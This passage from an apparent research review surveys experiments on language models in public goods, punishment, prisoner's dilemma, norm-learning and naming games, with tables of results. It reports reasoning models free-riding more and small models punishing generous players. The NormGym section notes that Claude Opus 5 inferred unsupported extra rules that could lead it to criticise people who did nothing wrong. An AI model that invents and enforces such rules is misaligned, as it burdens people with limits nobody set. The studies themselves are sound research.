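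Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found that people in some populations also punish generous players, a behavior known as antisocial punishment. The causes may differ between humans and models. Teo notes that free-riders may do it to retaliate against cooperators who punished them. Such revenge should make players punish more in the round after they are punished. In his simulations, however, the correlation between punishment received and punishment given in the next round was close to zero at every size, from −0.13 to 0.12.

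Teo describes the antisocial punishment as a reflex aimed at the most conspicuous contributor from the start. This fits the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models, which punished high contributors in round 1, before anyone had a reason for revenge, but not the 7-billion-parameter model, which punished low contributors in round 1 and high contributors over the game as a whole. Small models may instead match large numbers with large numbers, giving the most punishment points to whoever contributed the most without keeping track of what the points do.

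Teo treats the targeting results as a secondary observation that needs replication, because their direction changed with model size and their strength changed with wording. When his program could not read a reply, it recorded a decision not to punish, so the models may have punished more than the data show.

### Punishing on behalf of a stranger

Free-riders harm the players who punish them, so revenge or self-interest may explain the punishment. Third-party punishment removes these motives because the punisher was not harmed. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested third-party punishment with 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults and four models: GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they created 1,017 agents, each with a persona based on the age, gender and psychological test scores of one human participant.

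In each of 60 rounds, an observer saw one stranger divide 30 points with another. The split was either equal or favoured the divider, from 16–14 up to 20–10. The observer had 10 points and could pay a stated price, between 0 and 9 points, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The victim received no compensation. Every round involved new strangers, so the observer could not gain from changing a divider's later behaviour. Observers also rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were, on scales from −100 to 100, before and after deciding.

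All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing (the chance of punishing divided by the chance of not punishing) were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. For example, if people punished in 30% of cases, a model with 12 times the odds would punish in about 84%.

People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the price rose. The price affected them even though a punishment cost at most 9 points, worth 0.01 yuan each. The models behaved more as if they had a rule that any unequal split deserves punishment. Their punishment rate jumped between 15–15 and 16–14, then stayed high and nearly flat. They also responded less to the price, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more. An observer who followed such a rule strictly would pay 9 of its 10 points to take 16 from someone who had kept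 one point more than half.

The models also rated their feelings after unfair splits between 19 and 48 points more negatively than people did. More negative ratings went with more punishment, with a correlation of −0.73 in o3-mini and −0.19 in people. As the price of punishing rose, the link between unfairness, negative feelings and punishment weakened in people but grew stronger in the two reasoning models.

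To test whether the emotion ratings affected decisions, Liu and colleagues ran the game again without asking for them. Both people and models punished more when they had to report their feelings, and the effect was larger in every model except o3-mini than it was in people. Liu and colleagues call this the first causal evidence that emotion guides moral decisions in language models. The experiment shows that asking for the ratings changes decisions, but a question about feelings may also hint that the split is outrageous. They partly checked for this in people by replacing the emotion rating with a maths problem on the same grid, which led to less punishment, but they report no such result for models.

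The two reasoning models gave more weight to the price of punishing than the other two did, and their overall pattern was closer to the human one. Liu and colleagues compare this to children's development, in which rigid, emotional reactions gradually give way to weighing costs. But four models are weak evidence for a developmental path, and the release dates don't fit one neatly, because o3-mini came out before the version of DeepSeek-V3 used in the study.

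These results look very different from those of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, although both experiments tested o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, the latter in different releases. In the public goods game, DeepSeek-V3 punished about once for every 20 rewards. As an outside observer, it punished more than people did. The observer could not reward anyone, and the prompt presented an unequal split in five of six rounds, while DeepSeek-V3's groups in the public goods game contained almost no offenders. Willingness to punish therefore seems to depend on the choices available and on how clearly the situation presents a wrongdoer, so it is risky to call a model lenient or harsh based on one game.

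People place more trust in someone who has paid to punish unfairness towards others, and *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) reproduced this with simulated agents. The agents sent more money to punishers in a later trust game, but the effect was about half as large as in the human study (a regression coefficient of 9.0 compared with 16.5). The agents also punished 16% less when nobody would learn of it. The paper attributes this drop to concern for reputation and offers it as a prediction to test on people.

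### Punishment in rules that agents write

Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and there is little evidence about costly punishment in newer frontier models. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), which evaluates frontier models, includes a public goods game in which six agents make public pledges, inspect one another and vote on penalties. In one discussion, an agent pledged 15 tokens and urged the group to inspect anyone suspicious and penalise free-riders. Another pledged only 12, in case others broke their promises. The agents could describe deterrence, but calling for a vote is easier than paying to punish someone alone, so this exchange doesn't show that they would do the latter.

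*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) examined whether agents would write punishment into their own rules. Six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, played a public goods game in which they could pay 1 token to take 3 from another player. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two rules, and the group adopted those that won a majority. The study included ten runs of this game and ten in each of two other environments, a grid where agents gathered resources and a trading market. No group proposed costly punishment in any of the 30 runs.

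That finding is limited to agents paying to punish one another, which no group proposed. Some groups did propose a 5% penalty for contributing too little. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that a self-governing group is reluctant to impose sanctions on its own members. Another possible explanation is that the game eliminated its poorest player every ten rounds, so spending tokens on punishment moved an agent closer to elimination.

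For comparison, the researchers had a search program write rules for the agents, testing and revising them over 30 iterations. The final rules required every agent to contribute all 10 tokens each round and to spend a token punishing anyone who gave less. Groups with these rules scored 0.47 on a measure that combined productivity, survival and harm, compared with 0.38 for groups that wrote their own. Punishment can therefore support cooperation in groups of the same model, at least when the instructions specify whom to punish and how much to spend.

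The advantage of the externally written rules depended on contributions benefiting the group. The search had developed them for a pool that multiplied contributions by 1.5. When Niranjani and colleagues lowered the multiplier to 0.75, so that every contributed token shrank the group's total, these rules scored 0.48, compared with 0.54 for the agents' own rules and 0.51 for no rules. The externally written rules still required agents to contribute everything and to punish anyone who held back.

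## Does explicit reasoning make models less cooperative?

In the sanctioning game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran, every reasoning model contributed less on average than every non-reasoning model. In 2012, Rand, Greene and Nowak had reported a similar pattern in people: those who decided quickly in a public goods game were more likely to contribute than those who took their time. The researchers called this "spontaneous giving and calculated greed", and proposed that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection lets them suppress it. If language models work the same way, training them to reason at length may make them less cooperative.

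### The dispute about people

One explanation for the human effect is that cooperation usually benefits people in everyday life, so they cooperate out of habit and need some thought to notice that a laboratory game is an exception. This fits evidence that the effect weakens in people who have played such games before. The wording of the game also matters. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* (Cone and Rand, 2014) found that time pressure raised contributions in a public goods game presented as a competition, but not in one with the standard cooperative wording.

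Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014), in *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, failed to reproduce the effect in several experiments. They noted that it had also shrunk and then disappeared in Rand and colleagues' later studies with American online workers. By 2013, the median worker reported having taken part in ten public goods games, so experience may have eroded the habit of cooperating. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because its supporters can blame any failed replication on experienced participants.

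Capraro and Cococcioni (2016), in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, criticised earlier studies for giving participants ten seconds to choose but unlimited time to read the instructions, so that they could decide before the clock started. When Capraro and Cococcioni applied the time limit to the instructions as well, time pressure made people cooperate less in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

According to *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018), a meta-analysis by Rand covered 27 studies that manipulated decision time in social dilemmas. None of the twelve studies by groups unconnected with the original team found that time pressure increased cooperation. The 2018 study did find an increase, using a design meant to enforce the time limit and check that participants understood the game. The effect in humans is too uncertain to serve as a benchmark for models, but it is a reasonable source of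 hypotheses about them.

### Making GPT-4o reason

Li and Shirado tested the hypothesis on models in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. In their public goods game, each of four players has 100 points and contributes either all or none of them. The program doubles the contributions and divides them equally, so each player ends with 200 points if everyone contributes.

GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. Li and Shirado also required it to write a fixed number of reasoning steps before answering, and asked again whenever it wrote too many or too few. The contribution rate fell by about 60% with five or six steps, and was 33% with fifteen. Asking GPT-4o to review its first answer and decide again cut contributions by 57.7%, to roughly 40% of trials.

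In one trial with five steps, GPT-4o clarified its objective, worked out the consequences of contributing and of keeping the points, and compared them. In the last step it considered uncertainty and maximising self-interest, which nobody had asked it to do. Most of the fall in contributions came with the first five or six steps, so working through the payoffs at all seems to matter more than doing so at length.

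### Five pairs of models

Li and Shirado also compared models with and without reasoning in five pairs, running 100 trials of each game. For two pairs, they tested the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen3-30B, with its reasoning mode off and on. Each of the other three pairs consists of two separately released models from the same developer.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Share given in dictator game | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Contribution in public goods game |
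|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off → on | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |
| Qwen3-30B, off → on | 50% → 10% | 100% → 0% | 64% → 0% |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in all fifteen comparisons, but the size of the drop varied enormously. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still cooperated in more than 90% of trials after extended thinking, while Qwen3-30B stopped cooperating altogether. DeepSeek-V3 defected in 97% of prisoner's dilemmas even without a reasoning mode, although it gave away nearly half of its points in the dictator game.

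The results for punishment are less consistent. Besides letting the model punish a partner who refused to share, Li and Shirado had it watch one stranger take points from another. The taker gained 30 points and the victim lost 50, and the model could give up 6 points to cancel the taker's gain. They also asked the model for the lowest offer it would accept in an ultimatum game.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Lowest acceptable offer, out of 100 | Punishes own partner | Punishes for a stranger |
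|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 10 → 7 | 13% → 4% | 98% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 9 → 8 | 100% → 74% | 100% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 10 → 22 | 90% → 79% | 95% → 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off → on | 20 → 22 | 92% → 74% | 97% → 100% |
| Qwen3-30B, off → on | 28 → 21 | 96% → 57% | 100% → 59% |

Reasoning reduced punishment of the model's own partner in every model pair. It also reduced punishment on a stranger's behalf in the OpenAI, Gemini and Qwen pairs, but the DeepSeek and Claude reasoning versions punished in all 100 trials. "Calculated greed" describes o1's contributions better than its punishments, because o1 still gave up points to punish on a stranger's behalf 59% of the time. A player interested only in its own points would have little reason to do that.

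### Reasoning models in groups

Li and Shirado then had groups of four agents play the public goods game for ten rounds. The groups ranged from all GPT-4o to all o1, and Li and Shirado ran each mix 100 times. After each round, they told each agent what the others had chosen and earned, but they never said how many rounds there would be.

Groups of four GPT-4o agents gained about 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents gained about 740. These figures appear to be group totals that exclude the 100 points each player received every round. If so, the maximum was 4,000, and the GPT-4o groups collected nearly all of it while the o1 groups collected less than a fifth. The o1 agents contributed about 20% of the time throughout.

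In mixed groups, GPT-4o agents almost always contributed at first but contributed less as the game went on, and their decline was steeper when there were more o1 agents. The o1 agents contributed somewhat more than they did in groups of only o1 agents, but not enough to make up for the decline in GPT-4o's contributions. In groups with two of each, the overall contribution rate began at 57.5% and settled below 50%.

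The payoffs show why free-riding helped o1 only for a while:

| Number of others who contribute | Contributing leaves a player with | Keeping the points leaves a player with |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 250 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 |

Keeping the points always earns an agent 50 more in the current round than contributing them. But each member of a fully cooperative group gets 200, and a free-rider gets more than that only if all three other members contribute. In the experiment, o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents in their own group, at least in the early rounds, but lost any advantage over members of all-GPT-4o groups as contributions declined.

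### Whether free-riding is a mistake

A selfish player should free-ride in a single round with strangers, so calling this an error requires another assumption, such as that the model should care about the other players' points or aim for the best total. Li and Shirado warn that cooperation isn't always good, since people with harmful aims can cooperate too, and that free-riders easily exploit unconditional generosity.

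Li and Shirado's one-shot games are also hard to judge because the prompts described future interaction as uncertain, which was meant to stop models from playing as if the round were the last. A model could therefore reasonably contribute in case it met the same players again, but it could also reasonably keep its points.

The repeated game is stronger evidence because free-riding turned out badly there even by a selfish standard. Over ten rounds, each member of an all-GPT-4o group gained about 983 points, while each member of an all-o1 group gained about 185. That comparison does not show that any particular o1 agent chose badly, because an agent that contributes while the others free-ride loses 50 points a round. The mixed groups are clearer evidence, because a lone o1 agent had three partners that almost always contributed at first. Judging by the all-GPT-4o groups, they would probably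 have continued if it had contributed too, and it could then have gained nearly as much as a member of those groups.

Some doubt remains because o1 may have treated each round as possibly the last. Li and Shirado did not test whether telling o1 the number of rounds, or the chance of another round, would have changed its behaviour.

### What might cause the difference

GPT-4o and o1 came out seven months apart and may differ in more than their reasoning. Li and Shirado assume that models released close together by one developer have similar training data and design, but they can't verify this. But differences in training can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-30B went from cooperating in every prisoner's dilemma to cooperating in none when its reasoning mode was switched on, and GPT-4o's behavior changed when it had to write out steps. Training may still shape how a model uses its reasoning,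 which could be why turning on reasoning hardly affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The wording of the prompts might also suggest that a player should maximise its own points. Li and Shirado never explicitly told models to do this. They said only that the model was taking part in a study, described the rules and added that the best strategy was uncertain. But a game with points looks like something to win, and a model that reasons about its objective has to assume one if the prompt doesn't give it. Li and Shirado did not test a prompt telling models to maximise the group's total, so we can't tell how much of the gap depends on the goal a model assumes.

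The order of the options is another possible cause. Contributing was always Option A, and Li and Shirado acknowledge that they did not randomise the order. In SILICA, changing only the order of the actions sharply changed some models' cooperation. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A in at least 96% of trials in all four games with lettered options, so some of its apparent cooperation could be a preference for the first option. GPT-4o chose Option A in only 13% of trials when that meant punishing its partner, so it did not have a general preference for the first option. Reasoning also reduced giving in all five pairs in the dictator game, which had no lettered options.

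Perhaps the most natural explanation is that reasoning helps a model find the selfish equilibrium. In that case, a thinking mode that makes a model more strategic should also make it less cooperative. The results in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* do not fit this prediction well. Affonso compared three pairs of models in repeated games, and the thinking versions showed more strategic depth in all three, for instance when guessing numbers in the beauty contest. Their cooperation hardly changed:

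| Standard → thinking | Overall cooperation | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% → 39.3% | 68.5% → 67.9% | 5.1% → 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% → 26.5% | 54.0% → 50.1% | 11.1% → 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 31.0% → 36.6% | 54.8% → 50.7% | 8.8% → 22.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in Li and Shirado's one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but here it cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 because it forgave defectors more often. That isn't necessarily an improvement if the other player keeps defecting.

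The two sets of results may be compatible. In Affonso's experiment, the standard models also wrote visible text while deciding, so he was comparing some reasoning with more reasoning. GPT-4o probably reasoned much less before answering in Li and Shirado's games, since they reported in an earlier preprint that it took 1.85 seconds on average, while o1 took 25.89. If the first few reasoning steps cause most of the drop in cooperation, as they did in GPT-4o, further reasoning might make little difference.

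The selfish equilibrium also cannot explain refusals to help when helping is free, because a selfish player gains nothing from the refusal itself. There must be another reason, such as treating the other agents as rivals. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined such refusals among eight models and searched 8,807 of their private reasoning records for signs of deliberate non-cooperation, such as putting oneself first or using a request as leverage.

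### Reasoning about a long history

Repeated games give a model more to reason about, including every past defection. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models play four games for up to 500 rounds. They prompted the agents to aim for long-term rewards and told them that another round with the same players was very likely. Sustained cooperation could therefore serve an agent's own interests, so this is a fairer test of reasoning than a one-shot game.

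Showing agents more past rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Removing the instruction to reason before answering generally made the decline smaller. In the trust game with 80 past rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% of the time with it. This is an extreme case, because Liu and colleagues highlight the game in which reasoning reduced each model's cooperation most. In the other three games, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round even with reasoning and the same 80-round history.

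Liu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives an agent more room to list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify. To check whether the content of the history mattered, they replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented records of cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, although the prompt still covered 80 rounds. Reasoning may therefore make a model respond more strongly to whatever its prompt contains, including a history of defections.

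The style of reasoning may matter as well. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate in that game rose from 50.3% to 99.9%, and it also rose in the three games not used in training. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think further ahead.

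### Evidence from 2026 models

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, compared an older group of models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) with newer reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2). Each model played a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against a program that was either generous or extortionate. The generous program always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection, while the extortionate one cooperated just enough to keep its partner interested. The models also received information about the program's reputation and saw a face whose expression reacted to each round.

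The newer models were not more selfish overall. They cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds, and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 54.4%, compared with 42.9% for GPT-4o. Their behavior looks more like reciprocity than greed, because they cooperated in 91.2% of rounds against the generous program, compared with 74.4% for the older models, but in only 17.7% against the extortionate program.

The newer models also understood the payoffs better. De Melo and colleagues had both groups play the *harmony game*, in which a player earns more by cooperating whatever the other player does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer models always cooperated. An older model's cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma may therefore be less generous than it seems, since the same model can fail to cooperate even when cooperating is in its own interest.

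Calculation still affected some models' choices in the last round. Against the generous program, GPT-5.2 always defected in that round, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the program had a good reputation, and otherwise cooperated more when the face looked cooperative. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last round. The two experiments gave models different instructions and different information about the other player, so a model's last-round behaviour in one game may not carry over to another.

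These results don't show whether reasoning makes 2026 models less cooperative. The two groups of models that de Melo and colleagues compared differ in training data, size and safety training as well as in reasoning. In the main runs, only the newer models had to explain every decision, which can itself change behaviour. With less thinking, the newer models still did better than the older ones in the harmony game, so part of the improvement may come from training. De Melo and colleagues say that isolating the effect of reasoning would require switching extended thinking on and off in a single model, ideally with several amounts of reasoning in between. They would also like tests against partners that adapt, unlike the programs they used.

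## Can models learn a community's unwritten rules?

In the games described so far, the prompt gives the rules and the payoff for each choice. Newcomers to a real community seldom get such an explanation. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new employee at a care home who has to work out where to walk without disturbing residents, when anyone may change the television channel, and how people line up for snacks. Nobody has written these rules down, so the employee learns them by watching the others and noticing what they frown at or correct.

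A model may know a common norm, such as keeping quiet in a library, because its training text mentions it many times. It may also obey a rule stated in the prompt. Inferring an unfamiliar rule from what people do and how others react is a different ability. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge of common norms. Social Chemistry, for example, asks models to reason about rules of thumb that people wrote for everyday situations. A model could score well on it and still fail to work out the customs of an unusual care home.

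### Normative competence and silly rules

Researchers use the term *normative competence* for the ability to infer what a community permits from conduct and sanctions, and to act on it. Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell break it into three steps in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. An agent has to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviour and adjust what it does next. It can fail at any step, for instance by noticing a rebuke but attributing it to the wrong act.

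The definition builds on a theory that Hadfield and Barry Weingast published in 2012. The theory says that in a stable social order, members of a group agree on which acts deserve punishment and are willing to punish them, though the punishment may be only mockery, criticism or exclusion. Sometimes a court or legislature announces which acts are punishable. Otherwise, a newcomer has to infer the rules from behaviour: an act is allowed if people regularly choose it without being punished, and forbidden if it is tempting but people avoid or punish it.

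*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argued that learning a community's norms is a separate research programme from learning what people prefer, because norms are patterns in a group. Every resident of the care home might like to change the channel at will and still disapprove of anyone who does. In *Normative Modules* (2024), an early attempt to build the ability to learn norms into agents, agents criticised one another for harvesting the wrong crop. Once the community was large enough, an agent with a component for tracking norms learned to disobey an authority whose rules the community did not enforce.

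Recent tests use deliberately arbitrary norms, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called "silly rules" in 2019. A model can't have read about an invented rule, and it can't infer the rule by asking what would be useful, as anyone could with a ban on blocking a fire exit. Silly rules are also common in real life. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) gives dress codes and greeting rituals as examples, and cites research suggesting that such rules help keep a system of norms stable. A 2022 study by Köster and colleagues found that silly rules helped artificial agents learn to comply with norms and enforce them. But many real norms have a purpose, which helps newcomers guess them, so a model may do better in an ordinary office than in these tests.

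### Following a newcomer through NormGym

NormGym is a set of simple grid worlds, such as a café, a bank or a library, where six to ten agents run errands. The tested model controls one agent, the newcomer, and scripts control the rest. All the agents are subject to one hidden norm, drawn from a set of 50.

| Family | What the norm governs | Example | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Where agents may go | Nobody may leave by the bottom door | 12 |
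| Procedure | How or when an agent may act | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns | 11 |
| Coordination | How agents queue | The queue runs one step left, then straight away from the counter | 16 |
| Allocation | Who gets a shared resource | Orange agents leave by the left door, green by the bottom, blue by the right | 11 |

An agent can physically break the norm, but if it does, a red cross that everyone can see appears on it for one step. Reaching a goal earns 10 points and each violation loses the agent 20, so one violation cancels the reward for both of the newcomer's goals.

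Suppose the norm is that nobody may leave the café by the bottom door. For 200 steps, the newcomer runs errands that end with leaving by a door of its choice. At each step it receives an image of the café and a text description, chooses a move and writes down its current guess about the norm. One scripted agent ignores the norm, so the newcomer can observe violations. When that agent leaves by the bottom door, the red cross fits several rules in NormGym's library. The bottom door could be forbidden, everyone could be required to leave by the left door, or each colour group could have its own door.

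An attentive newcomer can settle this without breaking the norm, by watching agents who do nothing wrong. If an agent leaves by the right door and no cross appears, the left door can't be compulsory. If two orange agents leave by different doors and no cross appears, the groups don't have assigned doors.

Li and colleagues then fix the newcomer's last guess and test the newcomer in three new episodes in the café and three in a building it hasn't seen, with up to 100 steps in each. They arrange every episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm. Here they tell the newcomer to sit at the bottom right, which makes the bottom door the nearest exit. To pass an episode, the newcomer must reach both goals without violating the norm, so standing still doesn't count as success.

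### How well models do

| Player | Passed, familiar layout | Passed, new layout | Goals reached, familiar layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.3% | 0.6% | 38.3% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
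| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| People, best result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

The three frontier models reached most of their goals but often broke the norm in doing so. GPT-5.6 Sol passed more than twice as many episodes when the prompt stated the norm, so its main difficulty is working out the norm rather than obeying it. Most of what a model learned carried over to a new building.

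The human figure of 88% shows that people can solve most of the tasks, which was its purpose, but it doesn't show that the average person does better than Claude Opus 5. Li and colleagues recruited 50 people, who each attempted two norms from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each norm. The table uses only the best result for each norm. If every person had a 50% chance of succeeding, at least one of the four would succeed on about 94% of norms.

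The ranking of the top two models is also less certain than it looks from the totals. Each model had one learning period per norm and used the same final guess in every test of that norm, so one lucky or unlucky guess affects several results. The order also changes between norm families. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.7% of familiar-layout episodes with queueing norms, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on allocation norms, with 48.5% compared with 30.3%.

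### What the models learn from

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped, although violations continued to supply evidence. They improved most after a model's own violations, less after somebody else's, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour.

In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed from step 40 that agents must keep a distance from members of other groups. It then saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without receiving a cross. It dropped the idea only at step 96, when it received a cross itself. Human participants mostly reported learning from others, or from both others and their own mistakes.

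The prompts may explain part of this pattern. When the newcomer breaks the norm, the violation appears in the text and is kept in its memory. Crosses on other agents appear only in the image. The memory lists where the other agents were in the last ten steps, but not which of them had received a cross. A model therefore keeps evidence of another agent's sanction only if it detects the cross in the image and mentions it in its own reasoning. Li and colleagues did not test a version that reported everyone's sanctions in the same way.

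The models also inferred rules that did not exist. Claude Opus 5's final guesses often contained four or more rules, and 43% of all the rules it stated were unsupported. For a norm about queueing, it described the shape of the queue correctly, then added a required exit route and areas to keep out of. An agent that follows such extra rules will not necessarily break a real one, but it could take needless detours or criticise people who had done nothing wrong.

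GPT-5.6 Sol graded all these guesses, including its own. In a check with 30 people, about 70% of ratings agreed with its grades and 14% disagreed. The raters saw each grade and the reasons for it before giving their opinion, which may have made them more likely to agree.

### Telling a rule from a habit

A model could also pass by copying everyone else, without understanding which behaviour the community enforces. Li and colleagues tested for this with eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had passed every test. They gave all the scripted agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every step. GPT-5.6 Sol still passed every test on six of the norms and never mistook the habit for the main rule. It did worse on the two norms about forbidden doors. In the bottom-door case, it interpreted the pauses as signs of queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door.

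*Reading the Room* found much more copying in a different kind of community. Two agents running on GPT-5-nano discuss difficult exam questions with a newcomer, the small model Gemma-3 4B. The community has one of 48 silly rules about writing, such as including a smiley face or replacing "because" with an invented word. If the newcomer's message follows the rule, the agents share their answers and reasoning, which makes the newcomer more accurate. Otherwise, they reply only "No response."

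The newcomer could not learn the rule from a record of its last ten discussions, and Claude Sonnet largely failed with the same record. Wynn and colleagues then added a separate component that analyzes the community's messages and edits the newcomer's answer before it is sent. The most successful design rewrote the answer to resemble the others' messages, without ever stating a rule, and followed the rule about 61% of the time.

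Wynn and colleagues next gave individual members their own habits, which nobody enforced. The systems that followed the real rule most often also copied the most habits. One system's description of the norm combined the required symbol with a second symbol and two words that individual members liked to use. Designs that took refusals into account copied somewhat fewer habits, but they did not solve the problem.

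Wynn and colleagues gave members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, and limited answers to 200 words, so copying those habits left less room for the answer. They told the newcomer and its editing component about the limit. A competent newcomer would drop the sonnet but keep short habits, such as the smiley face. However, accuracy and compliance both fell by more than half when Gemma 4 31B, the best editing model, did the rewriting. Children also copy pointless actions, but research that Wynn and colleagues cite found that preschoolers copy fewer of them when copying has a downside.

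The two studies' findings conflict less than they first seem to. GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the small models used for much of *Reading the Room*, and Li and colleagues tested it only on norms it had already mastered. The sanctions also differ. A red cross appears right after a specific move, while "No response." could refer to anything in a long message. Real disapproval is often just as vague. Some failures in *Reading the Room* were probably counting errors rather than failures to infer the rule. Compliance was only 17% for rules that required a word to appear an exact number of times, and a model can infer such a rule but still miscount.

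### Practice helps only a little

Li and colleagues also tried *fine-tuning*, further training of an existing model on a narrower task. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They trained it separately on each family of norms, so the test norms were always variants of ones it had practised. In one exercise, the model read a record of past events and picked the norm from a list. In others, it chose a permitted move, judged whether another agent's move broke the norm, or did both.

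| Exercise | Accuracy on the exercise, before and after | Full tests passed, out of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0 |
| Pick the norm | 16.6% → 47.0% | 2 |
| Choose a move | 26.0% → 55.7% | 1 |
| Judge a move | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0 |
| Choose and judge | 39.7% → 70.2% | 7 |

The model improved a lot at every exercise, even with norms it had not seen, but little of this carried over to the full test, where it had to collect the evidence itself while running errands. The trained models still hardly changed their guesses after watching others. The best result was 7 passes out of 51 (13.7%), which is too few to say with much confidence that combining the exercises works better. A larger model might benefit more.

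Trial and error alone did not work either. Li and colleagues trained conventional learning programs, without a language model, for a million steps on each norm. The better of the two designs passed 12.7% of tests in the familiar café. Both designs spent more than half their steps waiting, apparently because moving risked a penalty.

### Forming a convention from scratch

Learning an existing norm is different from creating a new one together. Researchers use the *naming game* to study how conventions form. Agents meet in random pairs, each proposes a name from a list, and the pair succeeds if the names match. Nobody sees the whole group or announces a winning name, yet human groups settle on a shared one. Such a convention needs no punishment, because everyone benefits from using the name that others use.

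In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (*Science Advances*, 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported that groups of language-model agents also develop shared conventions. Barrie and Törnberg objected that the results would look the same if the models were reproducing an experiment from their training data. Ashery and colleagues published a reply, but Bin Tareaf considers the objection unresolved. A shared preference could also produce similar results, because if every copy of a model favors the same name, the agents will match from the start without influencing one another.

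SILICA's version uses 24 copies of one model, ten names and a memory of five meetings. A convention counts as established once at least 95% of the last 50 meetings end in a match. Ten of the twelve models usually reached one, and six did so after 50 meetings, the earliest point the rule allows. Bin Tareaf kept detailed records for five of those six. In all five, the first twenty meetings all ended in a match on the first name in the list, although random choices would match only one time in ten.

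Shuffling the list for each agent led to some real negotiation, but seven of the eight models tested this way still agreed in every run. Most of those seven took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long as before. The eighth, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed in two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long. The five models that had agreed instantly still settled on the same name as before, which suggests that they prefer certain names wherever they appear on the list. With shuffled lists, they needed only 75 to 129 meetings to agree, while simulated agents without preferences need about 2,076.

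Bin Tareaf also stopped the program from counting unreadable replies as the first name on the list, which may explain some of the delay. The tendency to agree did not reverse when he rewarded mismatches instead of matches. This result is harder to explain as negotiation, because agents that followed their payoffs would have avoided a shared name.

A committed minority can also change a convention. In human experiments, people who always use a new name can win over the rest once they make up about 21 to 25% of the group. Bin Tareaf tested minorities of 10 to 40% and found a tipping point for seven models, at 20% for two of them and at 30% or more for the other five. Gemma-2 and Mistral-7B kept the old name in most runs at every minority size tested. By this measure, most of the models that could form a convention were harder to move away from it than people are.

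## How do models treat others when they act for a person or a business?

In most of the games so far, models played for their own points. At work, an agent usually buys, sells or negotiates for a person or organisation, called its *principal*, and anything it gives away belongs to the principal.

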